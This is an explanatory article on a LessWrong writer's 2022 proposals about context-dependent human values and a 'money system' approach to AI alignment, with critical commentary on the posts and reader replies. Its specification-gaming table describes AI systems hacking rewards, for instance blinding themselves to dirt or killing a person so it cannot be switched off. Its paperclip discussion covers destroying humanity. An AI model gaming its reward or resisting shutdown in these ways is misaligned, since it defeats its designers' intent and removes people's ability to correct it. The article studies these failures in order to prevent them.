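# Q Home's account of how human values are structured

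## August 2022: human values as concepts that depend on context

Q Home is the pseudonym of a writer on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence (AI). In posts written mostly in 2022 and 2023, Q Home argued that human values get their content from context, from the system they belong to and from how people experience things. In Q Home's view, neither a list of goals nor an arbitrary utility function captures this. The account is informal and has no mathematical model. Few other writers have taken it up, so the main record is the posts and their comments.

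In early 2026 Q Home had 290 karma, LessWrong's tally of readers' votes. Fifteen of the twenty latest posts on their profile date from August 2022 to March 2023. Q Home wrote in *About Q Home* that their main ideas all concern high-level human reasoning, subjective experience or "informal semantics", meaning how concepts get their meaning.

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and an agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. If the only outcomes are tea and coffee, and the function gives tea 10 and coffee 4, the agent picks tea. It values a machine that pours tea half the time and coffee the other half at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, so it ranks the machine above a sure coffee and below a sure tea. A function with the two numbers swapped would be equally valid, because the formalism doesn't limit which outcomes get high numbers. They could go to worlds full of paperclips,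 the standard example in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want.

Alignment researchers ask what human values are because a powerful AI with the wrong goal could do great harm, and nobody knows how to specify the right one. One response is value learning, in which an AI infers what people value from their behaviour, words or feedback. But the AI needs some idea of what form values take. If it assumes that every person has a fixed ranking of outcomes, it will fit a ranking to whatever a person does, even if that person has none. In three posts between 19 and 27 August 2022, Q Home proposed that the AI should instead look for concepts that depend on context.

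### What makes a concept vague

The clearest of the three is "Vague concepts, family resemblance and cluster properties", of 20 August. It has 18 points and 8 comments, and among Q Home's twenty latest posts only one, from 2025, scored higher. Q Home calls a concept vague when it meets four conditions:

- The things under it share a family resemblance or a "family difference".
- It has no meaning outside context, but gets a specific meaning in a specific context.
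- Causation is a poor way to understand it. It is very hard to say what causes a thing to fall under the concept.
- As examples pile up, the boundary becomes more and more arbitrary and complicated. In a specific context the boundary is simple.

Games, health, human values, personality, most words and some hypotheses are all vague concepts in this sense.

Family resemblance is Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that things under one word may be linked by overlapping similarities, with no feature common to all. Q Home uses Wittgenstein's example of games. A handful of games have obvious features in common, but as more games are included, and then things people only sometimes call games, eventually anything can be one. Yet someone who hears "love is just a game" understands well enough what the speaker means. Q Home adds "family difference", the idea that an object may differ from every member of a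 group without any single difference separating it from all of them.

Olson's *Williamson on Wittgenstein's "Family Resemblances" and the Sorites Paradox* describes the philosopher Timothy Williamson's worry about this view, which is that if resemblance can extend a concept like "game", the concept may spread along a chain of resemblances until it applies to everything. Q Home accepts this spread but thinks it is harmless because context sets the concept's boundary. That answers the worry only if something in the context stops the chain, and Q Home does not say what it is.

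The heap of sand fits less well. If grains are removed one at a time, at some point there is no heap, though no single grain made the difference. Q Home uses this puzzle, the sorites paradox, to show that people can tell a heap from a non-heap but make no progress by asking "what causes a non-heap to become a heap?" But the boundary is still blurred when the context is fixed, with one pile on one table. That is vagueness in the usual sense, which *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* (Hampton, 2007) defines as the lack of a clearly defined boundary. This vagueness isn't the fourth condition on Q Home's list, though Q Home calls the paradox "at least partially relevant".

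Health is the better example. No list of conditions settles, for all purposes, whether a healthy person must be free of pain or a certain size, or whether someone with a beating heart can be unhealthy. Yet doctors and patients rarely have trouble with the word. Q Home extends the point to hypotheses such as "healthy people earn more money than unhealthy people." Nobody could refute this hypothesis in its most abstract form, but it is easy to derive specific, refutable claims from it. Q Home likens this to Imre Lakatos's picture of science, in which researchers protect a hard core of assumptions and revise the hypotheses around it when evidence conflicts with them.

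Q Home includes human values in the list of examples and elsewhere adds "freedom", but does not work through any particular value the way they work through "game". They rely mainly on an account of the word "good" borrowed from the philosopher Richard Boyd.

### Boyd's clusters and what holds them together

Q Home took the account from a video by the YouTube channel Philosophy Tube. According to its script, "good" refers to a cluster of things that tend to go together, such as friendship, love and fun, much as "healthy" refers to a cluster of bodily and other conditions, and nobody will ever identify the full list. This part of the script fits Q Home's view.

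Boyd's fuller original account, in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), starts from a family of properties that often occur together. It attributes this to a kind of homeostasis, like the self-regulation that keeps body temperature steady. Either some of the properties tend to bring about the others, or underlying mechanisms maintain the whole set, or both. The definition includes the mechanisms as well as the properties. For moral goodness, the properties are human goods: love and friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, art and recreation. These goods support one another when people have them in moderation. The mechanisms Boyd proposes include mutual respect, political democracy, rules of courtesy and ready access to education. An act is good to the extent that it fosters these goods or sustains the mechanisms that unify them.

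So causation defines a cluster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) gives the same reading. Health has a "robust causal profile": food and water promote it, disease impedes it, and energy and long life result from it. Goodness is supposed to be like that. Q Home's third condition, that causation is a poor way to understand a vague concept, contradicts the theory they cite in support.

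On a more charitable reading of the condition, Q Home may only mean that no single fact makes a thing healthy, and Boyd would agree. Boyd also agrees that some of the vagueness is permanent, but he thinks medical theory can decide some hard cases by finding out how the mechanisms work.

The two also differ over context, which matters more for Q Home's purposes. Boyd imagines a statistical study of medical practices that needs a sharp line between more and less healthy people where medical theory doesn't provide one. The researchers would draw the line so that it didn't favour one result over another. This looks like a case of Q Home's simple boundary in a specific context, but Boyd regards the line as artificial.

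Slater's *Natural Kindness* (2015) offers a cluster theory without mechanisms. It argues that causal mechanisms are neither necessary nor sufficient, and that what matters is the stability of the cluster. This theory would have fit Q Home's account better than a causal one, though stability is still not context. De Canson's recent *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* defends the causal view in the case of health, arguing that the disease process behind a set of symptoms is the sort of mechanism Boyd had in mind.

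On Boyd's theory, "good" refers to whatever causally regulates people's use of the word. If different things regulate it in two societies, their members are talking about different properties and cannot disagree about what is good, which seems wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the most influential objection to the school Boyd belongs to. Q Home has no causal theory of reference, but they face a version of the same problem. If "freedom" means nothing outside a context, two people who bring different contexts to the word may not be disagreeing about anything. The August posts do not address this problem.

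### The meanings of one word

Q Home thinks people have a better way to learn a vague concept with no definition than memorising every context, because the meanings of a single word have an internal structure. They stand in positions relative to one another, and moving between them takes emotion and emphasis. Q Home calls this structure a "gradient".

Q Home's example is the word "beast". In the archaic or joking sense, any animal is a beast, and the speaker's attention is on the world the animal lives in. Someone who calls a brutal man a beast is describing what he is deep down, while someone who calls a chess champion a beast is describing shallower personal qualities. A person interested in people's deepest qualities will therefore see the brutal sense as the main one, even if they dislike it. Having a goal makes the relations between the meanings simpler.

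A week later, in *Informal semantics and Orders*, Q Home took five meanings of "beast" and ordered them twice.

| Position | By how deep and specific the description is | By what the thing contrasts with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cruel person | Any animal (not a human) |
| 2 | Very skilled person | Cruel person (worse than most humans) |
| 3 | Someone's untamed side | Very skilled person (best among professionals) |
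| 4 | Something different or hard | Something different or hard (not some other things) |
| 5 | Any animal | Someone's untamed side (worse than oneself) |

"Any animal" moves from last place to first. Each ordering simplifies the word and distorts it a little, but Q Home thinks that enough orderings together would reveal the real relations between the meanings.

Q Home also uses the gradient to explain why definitions fail. When someone says "this is a bad day", the particular mishap hardly matters. The speaker is comparing the day with the one they might have had, and how they feel with how they might have felt. One event can set off several such concepts at once, and people do not know their own emotions exactly, so the physical and emotional sides of the meaning become entangled. This explanation is plausible for "bad day", but it is harder to see how it applies to "game", because two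 people with quite different feelings about football can agree that it is a game.

### The "colors" of places

Q Home had tried to make this concrete a day earlier, on 19 August, in *Statistics for vague concepts and colors of places*. The post had −1 points in April 2026, according to LessWrong's *Carving clustering reality* page, which collects posts on how to divide the world into categories. It has two comments, both by Q Home, answering an unnamed questioner.

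The simplest example in one of those answers compares the height of a cube with the height of a tree. Q Home says height has a different "meaning" in a cube because a cube's height is the same thing as its width and length. They draw two principles from cases like this. The first is that objects have definite properties only in relation to one another, as colours do in a spectrum. The second is that all the properties of one object are really a single property, which Q Home calls its "color". So "blue height" and "red height" are different kinds of height, while "blue height" and "blue flatness" are the same property.

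The questioner asked what any of this meant, and Q Home answered that understanding it might take a leap, since they could not reduce the idea to simpler ones. The cube example doesn't require that leap. The same ruler measures both heights, and an ordinary description can include the further fact that a cube's height equals its width.

The worked case is an ordering of paintings by Rob Gonsalves, whose scenes often contain impossible illusions. Q Home treats each painting as a place one could walk around in, like a level in a video game. The basic unit is a "detail", the smallest area where a person could stand. Details form patterns, and there are three main ones, from densest to sparsest:

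- Violet: the details create a volume with a clear shape.
- Grey: the details create something flat.
- Orange: the details create something too big or without a clear shape, like a cloud.

The method is to choose the main "colors", assign each place to one, and rank the places that share a "color". Small structures count for more than large ones. Places with clearly different patterns cannot share a "color", and a new "color" is justified only if enough places need it. Within a "color", a place moves towards whichever neighbour it would more easily turn into. If that does not settle the order, the place that seems bigger ranks higher.

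A valley formed by towers is violet. The picture also has mountains, but they are larger structures and count for less. A bridge is violet too, because of the space under it, but it would be easy to flatten, so it goes next to the greys. A platform and a plane covered with book tables are grey. The platform could more easily become a volume, so it goes next to the violets, and the tables could more easily lose their shape, so they go next to the oranges. Four scenes of towers, houses, fields and streets are orange.

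Q Home puts places with contradictory readings, called "anti places", in a separate sequence, a little like negative numbers. A clearing, for example, would be grey or orange by itself, but the surrounding forest turns it into a hole with a clear volume.

Q Home says that anyone who tried to state what causes a place to end up in its position would find only a network of overlapping similarities. This understates what the exercise achieves, since Q Home gives a structural reason for nearly every placement. The weakness is in the judgements those reasons rely on. There is no measure for "easier to turn into a volume", and the rule about size is inconsistent, since looking bigger moves a grey place towards orange but being bigger moves an orange place towards violet. A second person with the same rules and paintings could well produce a different order. Q Home knew that the method was unfinished,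 and the post opens by asking for help turning it into statistics.

### From ordering places to ordering everything

*Informal semantics and Orders* (27 August, 14 points, 10 comments) generalises the claim to every concept. Each concept has many versions, and the relations between them are "infinitely complex". People cope by ordering the versions according to some goal or bias. Each order is arbitrary, so people merge several into something less arbitrary. Q Home believes that cognition is this merging, and that it follows a rule about as simple as Bayes' rule or Occam's razor.

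Q Home explains the part about goals with two mystery boxes, in each of which one object appears every day. Box A's sequence includes a ball, a flower, a coin and a wheel. Box B's includes a flower, a knife, a toy, a gun, a hat and a shark's jaws. In the long run the contents are the same, and only the order differs. Q Home says the best way to understand Box B is to approach it with a bias such as "things may be dangerous". The bias is too general to refute, but it gives each change in the box an emotional weight. For example, the box may hold a lot of money one day and a nasty beetle that bites the next. Q Home says that even a person with the bias would not have expected the beetle, but they would find it full of meaning, because the emotional weight of the changes had been pointing in the right direction.

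The same post has Q Home's most direct argument against utility functions. In its thought experiment, you live alone on an empty planet until someone arrives who looks a little like a robot. You become friends, and one day she gets lost in a dangerous forest, so you have to decide whether to risk your life for her. Your reasons might be that you care about her, that her survival is the best outcome for you, and that she is a real person. Q Home restates these reasons in terms of one another, asking how certain each is, then how "real" each is, and lets the answers affect each other. Someone with a utility function is supposed to skip all that and calculate, but Q Home objects that it is unclear whether to calculate the utility of her life, your life, your life together, or your life given that she would want you to stay safe.

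A defender of utility functions could reply that the numbers attach to whole outcomes, which already include her wishes and your friendship. This answers the formal objection but leaves open where the numbers come from. Q Home has a reasonable argument here, because the person at the edge of the forest has no finished ranking to consult and must first work out what is at stake. That is a claim about how people arrive at preferences, and a utility function could still describe the preferences they end up with.

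One reader suspected that the mathematical language felt right to Q Home but wasn't useful, and asked for a very short post with the actual math and an example. Q Home replied, "I don't have a model," and said the aim was to narrow down which model to look for. Another reader called the post the "trippiest thing" they had read on the site in a while and suggested a small example with numbers. Q Home gave three sets, A = {9, 1}, B = {5, −3} and C = {4, 4}, and the task of trying to explain why the data rank them A, C, B.

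- By largest element, the order is A (9), B (5), C (4).
- By sum, it is A (10), C (8), B (2).
- By a merged rule, which adds the elements if that makes the number grow and otherwise takes the largest, it is A (10), C (8), B (5).

The merged rule and the plain sum both give the right order, so the merging achieved nothing here. Q Home also chose the merged rule by hand. The theory needs a method for finding such a rule but does not have one. Q Home said the example was probably oversimplified and bad.

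### Are there concepts at all?

One reader commented on the 20 August post that people should not treat concepts as things. In this reader's view, there are only patterns of behaviour and of neural activity, each of them unique, and speakers use whichever word is closest to the thought. The useful question is then what a person's use of a word in a particular context reveals about their inner state.

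Q Home answered that there are options besides concepts with fixed meanings and no concepts at all. Vague concepts may simply describe natural clusters, and people do manage to learn a language. The reader had also described words as having positions in a semantic space and drifting through it, and Q Home asked why those should not count as concepts. Q Home's objection seems right. Both think meaning depends on context, and their remaining disagreement is largely about what to call the structure that is left. Q Home's last reason was that they "absolutely 100%" wanted some concepts to exist, namely the personalities of other people.

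The second commenter was more sympathetic and more technical. They suggested that a vague concept could be a machine-learning model that acts as an "adjudicator" across a large collection of situations. Its scope is the set of situations it can interpret, and it applies one policy to all of them together. Each adjudicator expresses a tiny part of an agent's preferences. Where scopes overlap, several adjudicators decide the situation jointly, which extends the range of situations in which the agent can trust its understanding of its own preferences. Q Home applied this idea to films, treating "bad movie" and "funny movie" each as a small AI that discusses the films with the other AIs and trains them.

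Q Home took this as a sign that the "colors" idea might not be insane. The commenter replied that the sketch was not very meaningful and that one could make up such things for anything. They called it "theoretical fiction", related to real theory as historical fiction is to history. Q Home said that their own general post was mostly meaningless to them too, since what they cared about was "colors". But Q Home said that two vague sketches that resemble each other might still be worth having, because a specific insight into either could carry over to the other.

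The exchange led Q Home to suggest how these ideas might help with AI. If an AI understood that treating a conversation as a game changes what the conversation is, people could explain to it which such reductions are bad without giving it complicated explicit rules. Human values might also be easier to explain to an AI that saw "loving someone" and "making a paperclip" as fundamentally different, and not just by arbitrary definition. Q Home added that this was science fiction as long as nobody could model concepts and how their meanings change.

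Even if somebody could, the hope might fail, because an AI might see clearly that love and paperclips differ in kind and still prefer paperclips. Q Home partly concedes this in the 27 August post, where they say that the way experience works gives a mind a strong bias towards morality but not a sufficient reason for it. In the comments on that post, they said that if the discussion went nowhere, their next post might be much shorter and apply the merging of biases to human values themselves, with an example inspired by bodily autonomy.

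## September 2022: values as a system of trades

Q Home's next post, *Can "Reward Economics" solve AI Alignment?*, came out on 7 September 2022 and turned to human values, as they had said it might. It takes 18 minutes to read, compared with 26 for the previous post, and has 3 points and 15 comments on Q Home's profile. In a note on the profile, Q Home says some of their posts from before 2024 are worse because they were very uncertain how events would develop.

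Q Home proposes that an AI should model human values and the objects in the world as a "money system", that is, a system of meaningful trades. The AI would learn which money system is correct for its task, and its designers would rule out some that are obviously incorrect.

This rests on the idea that value can exist outside a person's head. A banknote matters to its owner, but it also has value because other people will accept it in exchange for things. Someone who killed everyone and destroyed everything to get dollars would end up with worthless paper. Q Home thinks other things are like this too, so an action can destroy the value it was meant to gain.

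In the standard thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips turns all available matter into them, including people. Q Home would ask it to make "paperclips that have the value of paperclips for humans". The AI could use any power it had, but killing everyone would fail the request, because nobody would be left to use the paperclips and because paperclips can't be worth more than humanity. The first reason follows from what paperclips are for, but the second depends on how much paperclips are worth relative to humanity, which the AI would have to learn from some source.

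Q Home hoped the idea would prevent disasters like this one, help explain how people learn values, and ease the trade-off between safety and effectiveness. In a draft, they wrote that an AI that does a job as a human would is safe but much less capable, while an AI that looks for the most effective method seems to need either perfect instructions or perfect morality. Ruling out the money systems that are definitely wrong would be a third option.

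### Paperclips at one cent

Q Home had already tried a cruder version in a comment, in which the AI has to make paperclips that cost one cent in the human economy. Destroying humanity would destroy the economy, so the AI could not do it.

A reader replied that this fails easily. If the AI takes the price from the last sale, it could keep the price from ever changing by killing everyone, since there would be no more sales. Q Home suggested requiring an active market. The reader doubted that anyone could define one, since the AI could create software agents that trade the same assets back and forth at a fixed price.

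Q Home answers with the idea they developed in the post, that an AI that can reason about reward systems should be able to infer that taking complete control of one is a hack, which no person could have been asking for. This inference separates merely unexpected solutions, some of which are very good, from nonsensical ones. It also replaces a complicated fact about economics, that monopolies are bad, with a simpler and more general one about controlling your own reward.

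The reader still saw no conceptual difference from the ordinary paperclip case, at least not without much more work, because markets, evolution and several kinds of machine learning are so alike formally that one can often be redescribed as another. Q Home replied that those formalisms describe how an AI thinks, whereas the money system is mostly about what it tries to achieve. An AI that works like a market is different from one that looks for markets in the world and studies their properties. This distinction seems right, but it doesn't help with the fake trades. An AI can understand that its trades are fake and still make them, unless it already cares about the difference between real and fake trades.

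### "Motion is the fundamental value"

The post's main examples are two dialogues in which a visitor questions the residents of small towns. People in the first town have one value, motion, and one rule, never to stop living things. The visitor doubts that anyone can manage with one value and no trade-offs, and the resident then smashes a bug.

The resident has three answers to the obvious complaint. Protecting the motion of extremely small things, down to cells and bacteria, would mean restraining or destroying almost every larger organism, and in the end the small things would move less too. There are also so many bugs that giving them a little more movement would require large sacrifices from everyone else. Finally, the resident isn't sure how high bugs rank on the list of living things, but isn't worried, because the exact definition shouldn't matter even in a hypothetical situation.

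The visitor turns to houses, which get in people's way. Without any physical obstacles, the resident says, people would be floating dead in space. A house takes very little movement from others and gives its occupants somewhere to move more freely, and people in the town don't mind. The resident defends rules against touching people without consent, screaming in public and lying in the road in the same way: without agreements there would be chaos, which restricts everyone. (The town does keep some "chaotic" zones.)

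Then the visitor asks whether a majority could vote to lock every person in a cage. Society would again be controlling movement, as it does when it agrees that people won't hit each other, so telling the two cases apart seems to require a second value. The resident says the actions look the same only out of context. When society agrees to ban hitting, it acts as a proxy for the value of motion, which both causes and justifies the agreement. When it locks somebody up without a good reason, it is no longer a proxy. The town would never have let majorities decide anything if a majority could destroy the value at any time.

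The town also doesn't try to maximise movement. Its residents may make the same calculations as a consequentialist, who judges actions by their outcomes, but they think maximising could lead them to exploit one person's freedom for some trivial gain.

Q Home admits that "never stop living things" is a simplification, but prefers it to a thousand values with impossible trade-offs between them. The value's complexity is in its bias towards movement at a certain level of the world, neither too small nor too large. It favours that level because people live and perceive there.

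Q Home calls this level the value's "granularity". A value destroys itself if its granularity is too high, as it would if the town protected bacteria, and something "eats" it if the granularity is too low, as seems to happen in the vote to cage everyone. Q Home suggests finding the right granularity by asking how a value differs from all its worse versions, instead of defining it as a state of the world. They compare the result to preference utilitarianism, which builds all of morality out of one small value, the satisfaction of preferences, and some method of adding preferences up. That method is also a bias, since somebody has to choose it.

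Granularity explains the bug well. It explains the cage and the houses less well, because the resident relies on the words "without a good reason" for the cage, and part of the defence of the houses is that people don't mind. Consent and good reasons look like additional values, though the resident could say that both ultimately protect movement. The hope that definitions will never matter is harder to defend. A town deciding whether to keep cattle in pens has to know how much a cow's movement counts, and granularity gives little help there because a cow lives at much the same level as a person.

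### "Sweets are the fundamental value"

In the second town, people have built an artificial general intelligence and asked only to eat sweets for the rest of their lives. The horrified visitor keeps guessing what went wrong, and the resident explains why each guess is mistaken.

The AI did not rewire people's brains to experience sweets every second, because sweets are objects, and seeing money doesn't make anyone rich. Sweets in a simulation wouldn't be real. Locking people in basements to eat sweets forever would make the sweets worthless, like a pile of money in a sealed basement. The town has other food because having only sweets would cause inflation. The AI doesn't add drugs to make the sweets the best in the world, since a dollar worth two dollars would no longer be a dollar. It also didn't give everyone one sweet and then kill them, which the resident compares to giving someone a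 dollar and then wrecking their expensive car. The residents are already immortal, because the loss from letting everyone die would far outweigh the effort of working out immortality and making sweets.

The visitor's last two questions are harder. The first is whether the AI would stop people who freely chose to eat sweets and neglect everything else until they died. The resident says it would, if the trade-off were reasonable, because it remembers what sweets originally were. The second is whether the AI has altered people's brains so that they never move on from sweets. The resident says it hasn't, because part of what makes something a sweet is that you can pass it up for greater values. If the town one day forgot about sweets, the AI would be sad, but it would accept this and keep helping people when they needed it.

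Q Home draws three rules from the dialogue and restates them with a hut that costs one dollar:

1. Sweets should exist. (Make sure you have a one-dollar hut.)
2. Sweets should have a sensible value. (Make sure the hut costs one dollar, or would cost that if it existed.)
3. The AI's actions should not cost more than the sweets. (Don't spend two dollars to get a one-dollar hut, or to get nothing.)

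In short, the AI should get the reward, avoid corrupting it, and act even without it. The AI may break the rule about existence if every way to make sweets costs too much. The rule about cost may be the most fundamental, since the AI still may not kill anyone even if sweets as people knew them disappear.

The rules are supposed to work for anything real that an agent cares about. If you want to save your friends, you don't want to do it by turning them into mindless zombies, and probably not through eternal torture. You may turn them into zombies if the only alternative is death and death is worse. Even if they are already zombies, you may not harm them for no reason.

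Examples in the drafts clarify the phrase "act even without it." In one, a colleague whose fiction you disliked has died. If you wouldn't burn their manuscripts, then the value the manuscripts would have had in other circumstances still affects you. Q Home calls this counterfactual value. In another, a dead friend used to enjoy your songs but hated to disturb people. If you blasted the songs through the whole town day and night, you would be exploiting one counterfactual value and ignoring another.

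The second dialogue leaves out where the relative values in the trades come from. The resident knows that a life is worth more than a sweet and that immortality is worth what must be given up for it, but neither fact is in the request for sweets. The AI also has to decide which properties of sweets are original. It reasonably treats an obsession with sweets as corruption and a loss of interest as normal, but people know this because they know what a good life with sweets in it is like.

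### Specification gaming as a broken system

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is when an AI meets the literal terms of its task or reward in a way its designers did not want. Q Home took inspiration from a list of cases by the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna and a video by the AI safety YouTuber Robert Miles. Q Home argues that in each case, the AI's solution implies a money system that could not be right for the task.

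| Task | What the AI does | Property the solution breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Build a house | Destroys part of an existing house and restores it | Building should add houses. This could go on forever with only one usable house. |
| Get a good score in a game | Raises the score endlessly with a single item | Rewards should depend on a system of actions. Infinite reward from one action leaves no system. |
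| Clean the room | Puts a bucket on its head so as not to see the dirt | The room's value should not change when the bucket goes on, or differ between two otherwise identical agents. |
| Develop a fast-moving creature | Makes a very tall one that falls over once | The result should keep its value after a single use. |
| Make a cup of coffee | Kills the person who asked, so that nobody can turn it off | The goal should not outrank whatever gave rise to it. |

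Q Home argues that the AI could notice these faults without a deep moral theory. In the game, for example, it could deduce from the structure that something is wrong with the connection between the item and the score. Hacking the score directly would be worse, and so would pausing the game forever, which stops the flow of "money".

Q Home also applies the idea to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle for agents that maximise expected utility. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill a quadrillion people if you refuse. Even if you think the threat has only a one in a trillion chance of being true, the expected loss from refusing is 10¹⁵ × 10⁻¹² = 1,000 lives, so maximising expected utility means paying. Q Home would pay five dollars to a mugger who can show a miracle. But if the mugger asks you to kill everyone, Q Home thinks you have to stop believing them, because you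 can't make any sense of your reality if you allow it. The principle seems to be that no single claim may overturn every other value in the system. Q Home accepts that disbelief will sometimes be a mistake, and a sad one for the people whose lives really were at stake. They don't say where to draw the line between these two demands.

### Corrigibility and Kant

Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let people correct or change it. Q Home thinks current approaches impose this property from outside rather than making it fundamental to how the AI thinks. A money system, by contrast, needs to be somewhat real, resist hacking, allow corrections when somebody finds a loophole, and stay out of any single agent's complete control. An AI that cared about keeping such a system intact would want its rewards to depend on an outside force it did not fully control, and Q Home considers this much of what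 corrigibility means.

Real money doesn't need all of these safety properties. Mining companies used to pay workers in scrip that only the company store accepted, and the scrip still bought groceries even though the company had nearly complete control. The safety properties therefore don't follow from the concept of a money system, and Q Home has to add them. In the sweets dialogue, an AI also overrules people's free choice because it has its own record of what sweets should be. If that record were wrong and people tried to correct it, the AI might treat the correction as another corruption of the system, which a corrigible AI must not do.

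Q Home finds a precedent in Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. If everyone stole, there would be no personal property and so nothing to steal, so stealing makes no sense as a money system. Q Home adopts Kant's style of reasoning but not his conclusions. They also compare this kind of AI to Kant's free agent, who "gives laws to itself", because the AI's rewards determine what it does but it has a say in the design of the reward system.

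Kant has to imagine everyone stealing, because one thief doesn't abolish property. Q Home's version of the argument is more literal when applied to an AI able to turn the Earth into paperclips, because that AI could destroy the system by itself. For smaller actions, it has a familiar weakness of such tests, which is that they can rule out actions that aren't wrong. For example, banks would fail if everyone withdrew their savings on the same day, but one person who withdraws theirs does nothing wrong.

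### The first readers

The first commenter thought it would be harder to get good properties for a whole system than for a single act, because one has to check many details in case some part of the system is pathological. They also couldn't see how the idea constrained the dialogues, which might have gone very differently.

Q Home answered that recognising a broken system may still be easier than understanding human values perfectly. As an example, they said they don't know how their body works but do know some obvious things that would destroy it. They expected the approach to be easy at least for small systems, and thought that working directly with a system's properties was far better than using obscure penalties. Later they said that reasoning about acts and reasoning about systems were the same thing. This puzzled the commenter, who had thought the difference was important.

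The commenter's counterexample to the house case was demolition. In a crowded city, builders often replace an old building with a better one because the land is valuable. The number of buildings doesn't grow, so the test would reject a good project. Q Home replied that different tasks assume different systems, and that the AI could learn to tell which it was dealing with or ask a human. Turning a worse thing into a better one is generally a much better idea than breaking and fixing a thing without improving it, but an AI has to know what "better" means to apply this principle.

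The commenter also pointed out that bars of gold are useless on a desert island, so money systems work only in some settings. Q Home replied that money was only a metaphor and that the post had said the same about the sealed basement. They thought it was good news that such facts hold for many systems, not only for human values. But the commenter had also made a more troubling point, that a participant who can do every job better than everyone else has no reason to use the market, and if it behaved well only because it needed goods from others, it can stop. A very powerful AI would be in that position. Q Home did not answer this part. Their best reply is that the AI should care about the system for its own sake, but the comparison with money gives it no reason to.

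The commenter ended by calling the post a "constellation of musings" that seemed somewhat promising but that they could not restate in their own words. Q Home offered a shorter version, in which an AI's actions can accomplish a goal or fail to, respect human values or violate them, and leave a system working or break it. Utility functions deal with goals, and models of human feedback deal with values. Only impact measures, which penalise an AI for changing the world too much, deal with systems. Q Home wanted to develop this neglected part and combine it with the other two.

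A second reader went through the examples several times without retaining the point. They liked the post as thinking out loud, but suggested cutting it to half or a quarter of its length, and asked whether it was about putting a price on movements of information. It wasn't, but Q Home used the idea to argue that reward hacking changes the flow of information inside a reward system, and deception changes the flow between an AI and a person. Most tasks assume the same kinds of flow, so designers could specify the bad kinds without giving the AI a complete understanding of human values.

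### Judging a system without knowing what people want

The argument depends on that last claim. Q Home uses "obviously incorrect" to mean incorrect for almost any task or economy, which is reasonable in the case of paperclips. Suppose there are ten kinds of things in the world, each with a total value drawn at random between 0 and 1. The chance that paperclips are worth more than the other nine put together is 1 in 10!, or about one in 3.6 million. So an AI that knew nothing about human values would still have grounds not to trade everything else for paperclips.

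The same calculation would stop the AI from trading everything else for human lives, though, because it treats all ten things alike. It also doesn't cover smaller trades. In another of Q Home's coffee examples, the AI runs over a baby to make the coffee faster. If the baby's value and the coffee's are both random numbers, the coffee is worth more half the time. The baby is not the reason for the task either, so running it over wouldn't destroy whatever gave rise to the AI's goal. Q Home's one other test, whether the person would think "I wish I didn't ask you", gives the right answer here, but it works by predicting what a person wants.

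The other cases fall in between. An AI could detect from structure alone that a creature works only once or that a building project adds no buildings. This doesn't show that anything has gone wrong, since an airbag works only once and a carpentry class may put up and take down the same wall all year. Q Home allows for this by saying "many tasks" and "almost any task", and by letting the AI ask when it is unsure. Used this way, the tests would be useful for flagging solutions that a person should review and decide on. Q Home wanted more from them, and the alignment researcher Abram Demski soon asked in the comments why the AI would not have to understand human values first.

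## September 2022: Abram Demski's objections and the "X statements"

Demski asked this because the AI in the post is supposed to make sure that things keep their "proper value", which he took to mean their value to humans. An AI that didn't know what humans value could not check this.

Q Home answered with Demski's own distinction between values and norms. An AI can respect someone's autonomy before it knows what they value or how much autonomy they want. Demski thinks norms result from complex negotiation between people, so they don't have to maximise anything, and that an AI can't learn them just by learning how people behave. Norms are also mostly prohibitions that leave other actions open. Q Home wanted something even more abstract than norms, the properties of any system or task. They thought an AI could learn to preserve these in very simple games before it learned anything about human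 values.

Q Home compared two travellers. One respects the law, so in a foreign country she looks up the laws and obeys them. The other wants to kill people. She also looks up the laws, but obeys them only until she has enough power to kill everyone. The law-abiding traveller's goal depends on what she learns about the country, and Q Home wanted an AI like her.

Demski replied that anyone who favours value learning would already agree, since their AI also starts out ignorant and learns what people want. The traveller also has the advantage of written laws, whereas nobody has written down what Q Home calls the "abstract laws of systems".

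### Prices and utilities

Demski also thought that giving everything a price was the same basic idea as giving everything a utility. If dollars are worthless once everyone is dead, then money is either an instrumental goal, pursued for the sake of something else, or a context-dependent terminal goal, wanted for itself. Demski considered the line between the two blurry, because observers draw it by seeing how much a goal varies with circumstances. For example, they might ask whether a basketball player would still try a slam dunk without the other players, the audience and the money.

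To illustrate the objection, suppose an AI's utility is the number of paperclips if people are alive, and zero otherwise. The paperclips lose their value when the people die, as Q Home wants, yet this is an ordinary utility function because it gives every whole outcome a number. So dependence on context does not by itself refute utility theory.

It doesn't make the AI safe either. Suppose a plan has a 1% chance of producing a trillion paperclips with people still alive, and a 99% chance of killing everyone. Its expected utility is 0.01 × 10¹² = 10¹⁰, so the AI prefers it to a guaranteed hundred paperclips. The function makes the value of paperclips depend on people but gives the people no value of their own. This was Demski's larger worry. He asked how designers would get an AI to care about the context, or to count killing heavily against a plan, when nobody can give it perfect feedback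 about the outside world.

Q Home later accepted that their idea might be compatible with utility theory, but said that translating it into those terms could still remove its good properties. People can try to restate their moral intuitions as precise goals, but Q Home thinks the intuitions have better properties. This is a reasonable defence. Roman and Arabic numerals can express the same numbers, but long division is much easier with Arabic numerals. Q Home would still have to show that an AI learns something more easily or more safely in their terms.

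Demski had himself argued against utility functions in their usual form. His 9 September comment about prices cites his essay *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (AI Alignment Forum, 2020), which argues against "reductive utility". This is the view that a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, that utility is a function from worlds to numbers, and that a computer can calculate this function to any desired accuracy.

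One of the essay's examples is a button worth 10 if you ever press it and −10 if you never do. Each day you don't press it is recorded as 0, and the day you do is recorded as 1. A program checking this record can stop when it finds a 1, but if every entry is 0, it will search forever. Reductive utility therefore rules out this preference, even though it seems sensible enough.

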